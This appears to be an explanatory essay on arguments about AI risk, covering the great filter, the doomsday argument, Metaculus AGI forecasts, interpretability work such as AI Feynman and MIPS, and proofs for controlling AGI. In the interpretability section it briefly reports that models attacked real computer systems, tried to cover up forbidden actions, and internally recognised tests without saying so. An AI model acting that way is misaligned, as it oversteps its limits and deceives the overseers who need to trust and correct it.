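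Garrett himself noted that a civilisation of machines could spread through the galaxy, yet he concludes that both the biological civilisation and its machines perish. A nuclear war started by AI weapons might destroy both, but he also describes a superintelligence that wipes out its makers with an engineered virus, which wouldn't harm the machines. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes the related objection that once a civilisation has AI and self-running industry, it is hard to explain why it wouldn't send out at least some quiet probes. We might not notice such probes, so they could exist even though we have detected nothing.

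A distant civilisation could be expanding conspicuously without our being able to see it yet. Ord calculates that one spreading at half the speed of light has already come halfway to us by the time the first light from its expansion arrives. The faster it spreads, the less warning we get. We can therefore learn more from the sky about our own galaxy, where any such expansion would probably have finished long ago, than about remote ones.

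The silence of the skies is poor evidence that AI is dangerous, because a takeover by machines doesn't explain it, though this doesn't show that AI is safe.

Rees expects machines to succeed us, and he thinks any aliens we detect will probably be machines too. A species might give way to its machines only a few thousand years after inventing radio, and the machines could then last for billions of years. If the biological period lasts 10,000 years and the machines last a billion, an observer who finds such a civilisation at a random moment has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the original species in charge. The argument assumes that the machines usually survive and remain detectable. Garrett's proposal requires them to die out quickly, so he and Rees can't both be right about what typically happens.

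### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicists Brandon Carter and Richard Gott tried to estimate humanity's future without considering any particular danger. Their doomsday argument starts from the number of people born so far, roughly 100 billion.

Gott's version assumes that you are equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. There is then a 95 per cent chance that you are in neither the first 2.5 per cent nor the last 2.5 per cent. If you are just past the first 2.5 per cent, 39 times as many people are still to come as have already lived. If you are just short of the last 2.5 per cent, a thirty-ninth as many are still to come. With that probability, then, between 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion people are still to be born. At about 130 million births a year, humanity has between 20 years and 30,000 years left. Bostrom's 10^38 lives are far more than this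 range allows.

Carter's version revises an earlier estimate of how many people will ever be born. You might start by thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity will end after 200 billion births and a 99 per cent chance that it will reach 200 trillion. A person picked at random is a thousand times more likely to have your exact place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion. Your odds on early doom therefore rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, or about 91 per cent.

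Gott's method is meant to be right for 95 per cent of all the people who use it. An obvious objection is that the ten-thousandth human could have used it to predict, wrongly, that humanity would end after at most 390,000 more births. Defenders accept this, and count the earliest humans among the 5 per cent for whom the method fails.

The assumption of random selection is easier to challenge. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) explains that the argument fails if you treat yourself as a random choice from everyone who might have existed. A long future contains a thousand times as many people you could have been, so your existence favours it by a thousand to one. This exactly cancels the shift towards doom, returning the estimate to 1 per cent.

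But a LessWrong post, *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead*, uses the same assumption to reach a pessimistic conclusion about Hanson's filter. If the hard step is ahead, many more civilisations reach our stage than if it is behind us. Our existence at this stage is then evidence that the hard step is still to come. Sandberg and his colleagues didn't reason this way, and their more comforting conclusion depends partly on that choice. Philosophers haven't agreed on which kind of random selection is correct, if any is, so neither argument is a sound basis for policy.

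### What the Earth's age says about natural disasters

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) explained in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* why life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't prove that planet-killing disasters are rare. However common such disasters were, everyone able to ask how common they are would be living on a planet that had escaped them.

For most natural disasters, they could look for evidence beyond Earth. Nothing has turned the other planets of the solar system into black holes in 4.6 billion years, and the sky contains many very old stars. The hard case was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or see where it had already happened.

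Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If a region of space escapes destruction for an average of τ years, its chance of lasting until time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be only about a twentieth as likely to last 9.1 billion years as 6 billion, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Since habitable planets formed over a long period and ours formed fairly late, τ is probably large. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural disasters sterilise a planet like ours less often than about once in a billion years.

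Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found that they had applied this reasoning too widely. Asteroids can't destroy a planet before it forms, so a planet's chance of surviving them for its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, and its formation date is no evidence of the risk they pose. The reasoning works only for disasters that would also have ruined the region before the planet existed, such as vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay.

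Tegmark and Bostrom also used their bound to assess particle accelerators, which some people feared might trigger such a disaster. Cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature, by one estimate at least a thousand times as often. Combined with the bound, this put the annual risk from accelerators below one in 10^12, which they called reassuringly small. Kent disagreed, because the loss would include all future generations. Bostrom's own figure of 10^23 possible people supports Kent's objection, since a risk of one in 10^12 would then amount to an expected loss of 10^11 lives, about as many people as have ever been born.

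As Tegmark and Bostrom said themselves, the bound doesn't cover disasters that people cause with new technology, because it assumes that disasters strike at a steady rate unrelated to human activity. The rate of nuclear wars, for example, was zero for billions of years until 1945. Accelerators are an exception only because cosmic rays have caused the same kind of collisions since long before there were physicists. A superintelligent machine has no natural counterpart, so the Earth's long survival is no evidence about whether we would survive building one.

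## Metaculus and the attempt to put numbers on AI timelines

One way to estimate when someone will build a machine as capable as a person is to ask many people and score their predictions. Aguirre tried this approach to forecasting in November 2015, when he launched the website Metaculus with Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist and then his colleague at Santa Cruz, and Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. According to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, they wanted to find out whether a crowd's combined guesses could produce reliable predictions, which might also help scientists decide what to work on. Early questions covered the temperature of 2016, evidence of aliens and self-driving taxis.

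Metaculus is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. It runs tournaments for clients, sets up private versions of the site and hires out its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros. It has also relied on grants, the largest of which was $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy had earlier helped pay for FLI's first grants.

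### How the scoring works

Each question comes with background, resolution criteria that define the answer, and fine print for awkward cases. Metaculus resolves the question when the answer is known, or declares it ambiguous if the criteria don't settle it. Until then, users can change their forecasts as often as they like. They enter a single probability for a yes-or-no question, and a probability distribution over possible dates for a question about when something will happen. The median of that distribution is the date they think the event is as likely to come before as after.

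The basic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose Ann gives an event 80 per cent and Ben gives it 60 per cent. If it happens, Ann scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 and Ben scores ln 0.6 = −0.51. If it doesn't, Ann scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 and Ben scores ln 0.4 = −0.92. So Ann beats Ben by 0.29 if the event happens and loses by 0.69 if it doesn't. Anyone who gave zero probability to what happened scores minus infinity.

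This is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If Ann believes 80 per cent and enters *q*, her expected score is 0.8 × ln *q* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *q*). She expects −0.50 if she enters 80 per cent, −0.64 if she exaggerates to 95 and −0.59 if she hedges at 60. A simpler rule, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists beside the logarithmic one, penalizes forecasters by the distance between their forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under that rule, Ann's expected penalty would be 0.32 if she were honest and only 0.20 if she claimed to be certain.

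Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that users were confused by logarithmic scores, which can never be above zero on a yes-or-no question. The site therefore also gives a Peer score, which multiplies the logarithms by 100 and compares each forecaster with the others. With only Ann and Ben forecasting, she would get +29 and he would get −29 if the event happened.

A proper scoring rule doesn't necessarily reward effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a complaint about Metaculus's older points system, under which users could gain points on many questions even if their forecasts were as wrong as possible. Users who wanted points therefore had a reason to forecast on all of those questions without thinking hard about any of them. Peer scores fix this because the average forecaster gets zero.

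They can't fix the scoring of extinction, though. Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and in mid-2026 its 168 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent. If the answer is yes, nobody will be alive to receive points, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should enter zero, whatever they believe. The people who answered may well have been sincere, but the scoring didn't reward sincerity.

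### How the crowd becomes one number

For yes-or-no questions, the community prediction is a median, so one frivolous forecast of 99 per cent barely moves it. For dates and quantities, Metaculus averages everyone's distributions into one. Both methods give recent forecasts more weight. Its published formula gives the *n*th-oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√*n*, so with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 200 forecasts have more than 90 per cent of the weight.

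This keeps the prediction up to date, since many users enter a forecast once and never come back. But the large number of forecasters shown beside a question is a poor guide to how many people are behind the current prediction, and a couple of hundred active users can change that prediction a lot in a few weeks.

### The two questions about AGI

The better-known AI question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. It opened in January 2020. A single system has to be able to do all of the following:

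- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person by exchanging text;
- score at least 90 per cent on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
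- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so nobody can meet the criteria by bundling four separate programs together.

The question about the first "general" AI system opened that August and has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. It must average 90 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions from 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each. It must also solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

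The community's median dates have moved a great deal:

| When the community forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| September 2023 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Winter 2024–25 | October 2026 | April 2030 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. According to the article, the median moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Tegmark and Omohundro quoted the September 2023 figures in their proposal for provably safe AI. The winter figures come from Metaculus' question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

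Neither question had resolved by late July 2026, and it isn't obvious how the weaker one will. The Loebner Prize last took place in 2019, and nobody ever won the silver medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), attracted five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. For the weaker AGI question, the site's moderators have said they will accept an equivalent test with well-informed judges, but someone would still have to hold one. The limit of ten SAT exams is also a problem, because companies train their systems on much of the internet and can't easily show how many exams were in it.

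The Metaculus criteria have become too easy in one way and too hard in another. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI can clearly do school mathematics, yet a system could have that ability for years without meeting the Metaculus condition.

The bet between Rees and Pinker went wrong in much the same way, because the Metaculus question they used resolved without establishing where the virus came from.

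### How good is the record?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Metaculus publishes a calibration chart for its resolved questions, and the community does fairly well. Calibration alone doesn't require much insight, since a forecaster who gives every horse in a ten-horse race a 10 per cent chance of winning is perfectly calibrated.

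On AI questions with a numerical answer, the Metaculus community's average error was 0.096 on a standard measure, against 0.172 for someone who spread their forecast evenly over the permitted range. The community did less well on yes-or-no questions about AI. All of these questions had already resolved, so most concerned events within a year or two of the forecast. The results suggest that the community knows something about AI, but they are only weak evidence that it can predict when AGI will arrive.

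Some longer forecasts made elsewhere can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, recruited 169 people for a tournament on risks to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Those questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so the groups could still have differed in accuracy on any one subject.

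Some groups do seem to have predicted recent AI progress better than others. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026, 28 years earlier. He has argued since early 2025 that AGI may come by 2030, so this conclusion suits his view, but he also reports his own errors, such as giving the mathematical result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment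 or economic growth yet.

AI has far exceeded expectations on mathematics, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the Metaculus dates are too late as well. In 2023 the community expected weakly general AI by January 2026, and that month passed without a resolution. One missed median proves little, because forecasters gave the event only an even chance of happening by then. Still, the question stayed open despite the progress in mathematics, which suggests that its resolution depends on something other than raw ability, such as whether anyone runs the tests.

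### Twenty years apart

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts for AGI in spring 2026 were about twenty years later than Metaculus's. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The typical member of either group put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Allowing for the other 20 per cent, the experts' figures imply that the probability of AGI does not pass 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

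Much of the gap comes from the definition. For the panel, AGI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel also had to agree that it existed. A system could pass every test on Metaculus and still fall far short of this definition.

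Some of the gap is probably real disagreement, since Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who choose to forecast AGI are likely to think it is coming. The panel mostly avoids this problem because its members were selected, but they have been too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be 80 per cent reliable at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A system had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

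### Machines that forecast

Since 2024 Metaculus has also run tournaments between AI forecasters and people. In spring 2026 a team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots did not see the Pros' answers. Typical questions in the series were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

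The Pros have won every round, but their lead has almost vanished. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. A score of −20 roughly means that the Pros gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of one per cent more. The last two results are too close to show which team was better. The best individual forecasters are still human, but four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

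The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result on its own benchmark. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts that all came from a single round in 2024. The criticism is fair, and the institute had listed the problem among its own caveats. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and AI systems forecast at the same time.

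These contests don't show whether AI is better than people at predicting when AGI will arrive, because they only use questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and says researchers need to learn how far this carries over to less ordinary ones.

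Alexander had already run into the problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development and enforce it by monitoring data centres, and they answered 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Those odds are bad news for Alexander, whose allies are campaigning for such a treaty, and for Aguirre, whose proposed limits on computing power would need something like it. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside the range where these systems are reliable. He may be right, but anyone who dislikes the Metaculus dates for AGI can dismiss them on the same grounds.

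### What the dates can support

Many users suspect that the criteria fall short of what people mean by AGI. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market on Manifold, put the chance that the harder question would be too weak at 76 per cent. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, warns that a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to work independently enough to replace employees. The defence is that a test with known faults is better than no test. Hawking's "within 100 years" could hardly be wrong, but anyone can see what the Metaculus forecasters predicted and when they changed their minds.

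That defence works only if forecasters answer the question as written, and some may be answering a vaguer one about when AI will feel human. In mid-2026 Metaculus users put superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, it would arrive in January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But it would be odd for superintelligence to arrive before a less capable general system. Either forecasters expect the model-car requirement to delay the general AI date, or they aren't considering the questions together.

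The lack of feedback is a harder objection to answer. Someone who forecasts elections badly finds out within months and can improve, but nobody has yet learned that their date for AGI was right. The changes in the table partly make up for this, because good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. From 2020 to 2023 the weakly general median moved 24 years earlier, which suggests that the community was slow to take in the evidence. Since then it has moved in both directions, and between the winter of 2024–25 and June 2026 it moved 20 months later, so the community isn't simply shifting towards earlier dates.

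Metaculus's founder, Aguirre, runs FLI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, and Tegmark has cited the site's medians as a reason for urgency. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with the forecasts to support these campaigns, and a campaigner who could do so would probably not have let the date slip by 20 months. It is more plausible that the connection affects who joins the site, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to hear of it. A reader who sees "Metaculus predicts 2032" in a paper by Tegmark should at least know about the connection and look up which event the forecast was for.

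Quoting a median also leaves out most of the forecast. In July 2026 the community gave the first general AI system a 25 per cent chance of arriving before late March 2028 and a 25 per cent chance of arriving after October 2036. The early end of that range matters more than the middle to a government deciding whether to prepare, just as people don't wait to build a flood wall until a flood is more likely than not. Even the more cautious experts' answers imply about a 20 per cent chance that a machine will outperform most professionals at nearly all their desk work by 2039.

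## Turning trained neural networks into readable formulas and programs

At MIT, Tegmark has researched how to turn a trained neural network into a formula or program that a person can read, as one way to prepare for AGI. A neural network does a long series of simple calculations using numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the answers are good. A large language model can have a trillion parameters, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

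### Learning versus running

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) trace the idea to "Intelligible Intelligence", a talk Tegmark gave at an AI conference in 2018. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that their opacity adds nothing to that power.

A computer can't find a Python program that translates French by trying every possible program, because there are far too many, and a program that fails gives little hint of how to fix it. Training can improve a neural network step by step, because the network's parameters can change by tiny amounts and calculus shows which changes would reduce the error. This advantage ends once training is over, so engineers could then work out what the network had learned and run ordinary software that does the same calculation. Tegmark and Omohundro expected no loss of performance from the switch.

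Tegmark and Omohundro are right that running a program doesn't require a network, but this doesn't guarantee a readable replacement. Anyone could write out a network's multiplications in Python, and the result would be a trillion numbers long and as opaque as before. A useful replacement has to be much shorter, which is possible only if what the network learned has a simple pattern. They note that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, so a short program for these tasks either doesn't exist or is very hard to find.

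### AI Feynman

Physics is a promising place to look for short formulas. Johannes Kepler spent four years and about 40 failed attempts on the orbit of Mars before he found that it was an ellipse. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) automated this kind of search. Their program takes a table in which each row lists the values of several quantities and a result, and searches for the formula that connects them.

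Trying every formula soon becomes impossible. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are about 577 billion strings of ten symbols and more than 10^23 strings of twenty. AI Feynman therefore looks for features that make physics formulas simpler than most. Newton's law of gravitation shows how this works. The force between two bodies is

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / [(*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *z*₁)²],

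where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, and the other letters give the bodies' positions. The program receives numbers for these nine inputs and the force, along with the units of each, such as metres or kilograms.

| Step | What the program discovers | Inputs left |
|---|---|---|
| Match the units | Only ratios matter, such as *m*₂/*m*₁ | 6 |
| Test for symmetry | Only the difference between the two *y* positions matters | 5 |
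| Test again | The same holds for the *z* positions | 4 |
| Test for separability | The mass ratio multiplies everything else | 1 and 3, as separate problems |
| Turn the second part upside down | It is a simple sum of squares | solved |

The symmetry test checks whether the force stays the same when both bodies move an equal distance in the same direction. The table rarely contains the two rows needed to check this, so the program trains a neural network on the data to estimate the missing values, though the finished formula does not include the network. The program tests for separability in a similar way, by checking whether *f*(*x*, *y*) equals *f*(*x*, *c*) × *f*(*k*, *y*) / *f*(*k*, *c*) for fixed values *k* and *c*.

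AI Feynman recovered all 100 test equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software recovered 71. On 20 harder equations from other textbooks, it raised the success rate from 15 to 90 per cent. These results were impressive in 2019, but the test was easier than real research because Udrescu and Tegmark knew that a formula existed, supplied the right variables and left out equations with derivatives or integrals. Finding the formula for gravity still took about 100 minutes and a million rows of data, and the method tolerated errors in the data of only about one part in 100,000.

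Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, made the method far more robust to noise and had it look for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. Researchers have since used AI Feynman to recover the orbit of Mars from Kepler's tables. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applied it to the Moon, but warned that such methods still depend on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates. Choosing them can be most of the work of finding a formula. For example, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards when seen from the Earth, and its path is an ellipse only relative to the Sun.

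### From a network to a Python program

AI Feynman uses a network to study data. To make AI systems themselves readable, researchers have to work out what the network is doing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, a paper from Tegmark's group, did this automatically for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a memory, which is a short list of numbers. At each step it computes a new memory from the old one and the next item, *h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ), and then an output from that memory, *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ). The method, called MIPS, has to find readable versions of *f* and *g*. It works in four steps:

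1. It searches for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the network. Many different sets of parameters produce exactly the same behaviour, and training ends up with an arbitrary and usually messy one. MIPS converts it to a standard form, much as a physicist chooses convenient coordinates.
3. It translates the memory into whole numbers or bits (zeros and ones). If a memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for example, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the network is really storing 1, 2, 4 or 5.
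4. It lists how the memory changes at each step, finds the shortest formulas that reproduce the list, and puts them into a Python program. Some of this search uses code from AI Feynman.

The second step, simplification, can make a large difference. Without it, MIPS turned a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read into a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With simplification, the resulting program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

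Binary addition is the clearest example. The network reads two binary numbers one column at a time, from the right. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its memory states, the points fell into four tight clusters. The four clusters represent two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS found a rule for each, based on how many of the two input digits and the old carry are 1. The digit to write is 1 if that number is odd, and the new carry is 1 if it is at least two.

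To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), the program starts with 1 + 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 1 + 0 plus the carry, so the program again writes 0 and carries 1. The last column contains only the carry, so the program writes 1, giving 100, which is 4 in binary. Children learn the same method for decimal numbers, but nobody had programmed the network to carry. Michaud and colleagues also proved, with some manual work, that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

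MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30. The comparison favoured MIPS, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only one pair of ten-item lists per task and had three tries, while each network trained on thousands of examples at a time for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues had also dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn. They claimed only that the two approaches complement each other, which the results support.

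The failures are more informative about scaling. MIPS couldn't extract a program for finding the largest number seen so far, a beginner's exercise. It failed on some tasks because a few entries in its list of memory changes were wrong, and on others because the network stored information in continuous quantities that don't reduce to whole numbers.

### How far a physicist's approach can go

Both methods rely on the physicist's habits of choosing the simplest formula that fits, using symmetry to remove irrelevant detail, and starting with cases small enough to solve completely. Physicists understood the hydrogen atom before they tackled heavier ones, and starting small worked because the same laws govern all atoms. Nobody knows whether a network that adds binary numbers has as much in common with one that holds a conversation.

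Parts of MIPS won't scale as they are. It decides which cluster stands for which bits by trying every possible assignment, and there are 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The largest memory any of its 62 tasks needed was 81 numbers. A better search could help, but if a network's knowledge is mostly a vast collection of separate facts, there may be no short program to find.

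Tegmark's answer to this comes from an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, in which he predicted that most of a large language model's parameters would turn out to store facts, and that researchers could separate these from a much smaller set of algorithms. His group had found a map of the world stored inside one such model, for instance. Researchers could then move the facts into a database and would need to check only the algorithms. But facts and algorithms may be hard to separate. A doctor's judgement that a patient looks ill, for example, draws on thousands of remembered cases and isn't clearly a fact or an algorithm.

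### The 2023 conference and the growth of the field

MIPS belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to find the algorithms a trained network has learned by examining its internal parts. In May 2023 MIT hosted a conference on the subject. Tegmark and Omohundro called it the field's largest so far, and printed a photograph of the participants to show how few there were. In his talk there, which he summarises in *Provably Safe AGI* (2023), Omohundro argued that existing alignment methods were too "soft" to guarantee safety. He and Tegmark published their joint proposal four months after the conference.

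Chris Olah and others were already tracing circuits in image-recognition networks by 2019, so the conference didn't start the field. But it gave a small, scattered group a place to meet, and larger venues followed. According to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Barez, Chan and colleagues, Tegmark helped organise a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2024. The programme of NEMI (2024), a New England workshop series, shows that he also opened its meeting that year.

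By January 2025 the field was large enough for researchers from universities, AI companies and independent groups to review it jointly. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concluded that many problems needed solving before most of the practical benefits could arrive. Tegmark and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic were co-authors.

### The dispute over full explanation

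Less than two years later, Lindsey's team changed direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had described the field's goal as something like a highly accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

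Lindsey's reasons were partly about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only their output may miss misbehaviour. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. These are good reasons to work on something else first, but they don't show that full explanation is impossible. The change still counts a little against Tegmark's programme, because a team whose main aim was full understanding would probably have kept going if it had seemed close to success.

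Anthropic has had some success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the pattern. The method revealed cases in which Claude's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

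Such a description can alert people to a problem, but it can be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude with other methods. An extracted program is more useful for guarantees, because anyone can run it and compare its answers with the network's. For now, researchers can get exact programs from tiny networks but only imperfect descriptions of large models.

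Some researchers think the pessimism is premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, a basic unit of the network, and that nobody could interpret the neurons without first untangling those ideas. Cammarata audited a language model with 32 billion parameters and estimated that about 90 per cent of its units had one main function. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by a generous standard.

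He calls this a working hypothesis, and the audits are preliminary. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, so there is also money at stake. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters, praises the work but notes that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to models whose designs companies keep secret. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is far from having a program that could replace the network, though it would make the search for such a program more promising.

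### "Cats can't code"

Tegmark's recent work relies less on taking networks apart. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he described "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Others still pursue the earlier approach. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites MIPS, looks for programs that explain attention, a central component of language models.

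In the same talk, Tegmark gave a reason to expect extraction to get easier. "Cats can't code", he said, while people can write a modest fraction of what they know as software. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at writing what it knows as code that people could check.

The comparison with cats is weak evidence. People can export more than cats can, but they have also learned many things they can't put into words, such as how to recognise a friend's face. A more intelligent system might gain such skills faster than it learned to explain them. It would then be able to export more in total, but a smaller fraction of what it had learned.

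Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that a system might have to reach AGI before it could convert all its knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. They hoped a separate AI system could instead examine the network from outside, as MIPS does on a tiny scale.

Researchers could test Tegmark's conjecture with a series of increasingly capable models. They would ask each model to write ordinary software for tasks it does well itself, such as translating Welsh or describing photographs, and measure how much of the model's accuracy the software kept on new examples. They would have to limit the software's length, or a model could copy its own parameters into it. They should also choose tasks for which nobody has published a good program, since a model might otherwise repeat what human programmers had written. The conjecture predicts that the software will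 keep a larger share of the accuracy with each stronger model. It is probably wrong if the software falls further behind as the models improve at translation.

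## The proposal for provably safe systems

In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro published a paper subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI", which proposed using mathematical proofs to guard every dangerous machine, from DNA synthesisers to the chips that run AI. They expected any AGI to be at least as good at breaking into computers as today's best human hackers. They argued that training such a system to behave well wouldn't be enough, because the training might fail or somebody might build a hostile system on purpose. They wanted to make harmful actions impossible whatever the AI's goals were, and hoped proofs could do this because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

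### The parts of the system

The proposal's broadest term is "provably compliant system", meaning anything that provably meets a formal specification. Such a system can consist of hardware, software, social rules or a mixture. A laboratory would qualify, for example, if proofs covered its locks, software and procedure for admitting staff. Provably compliant hardware is the physical part, such as a lock that opens only with the right key or a graphics chip that won't run software that lacks a proof of compliance.

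Proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) used it to let the core of an operating system safely run small programs from untrusted sources. The operating system published a safety policy, and the program's supplier attached a proof that the program obeyed it. Checking the proof took one to three milliseconds, and the program could then run at full speed. If someone altered the program in transit, either the check failed or the altered program was still safe.

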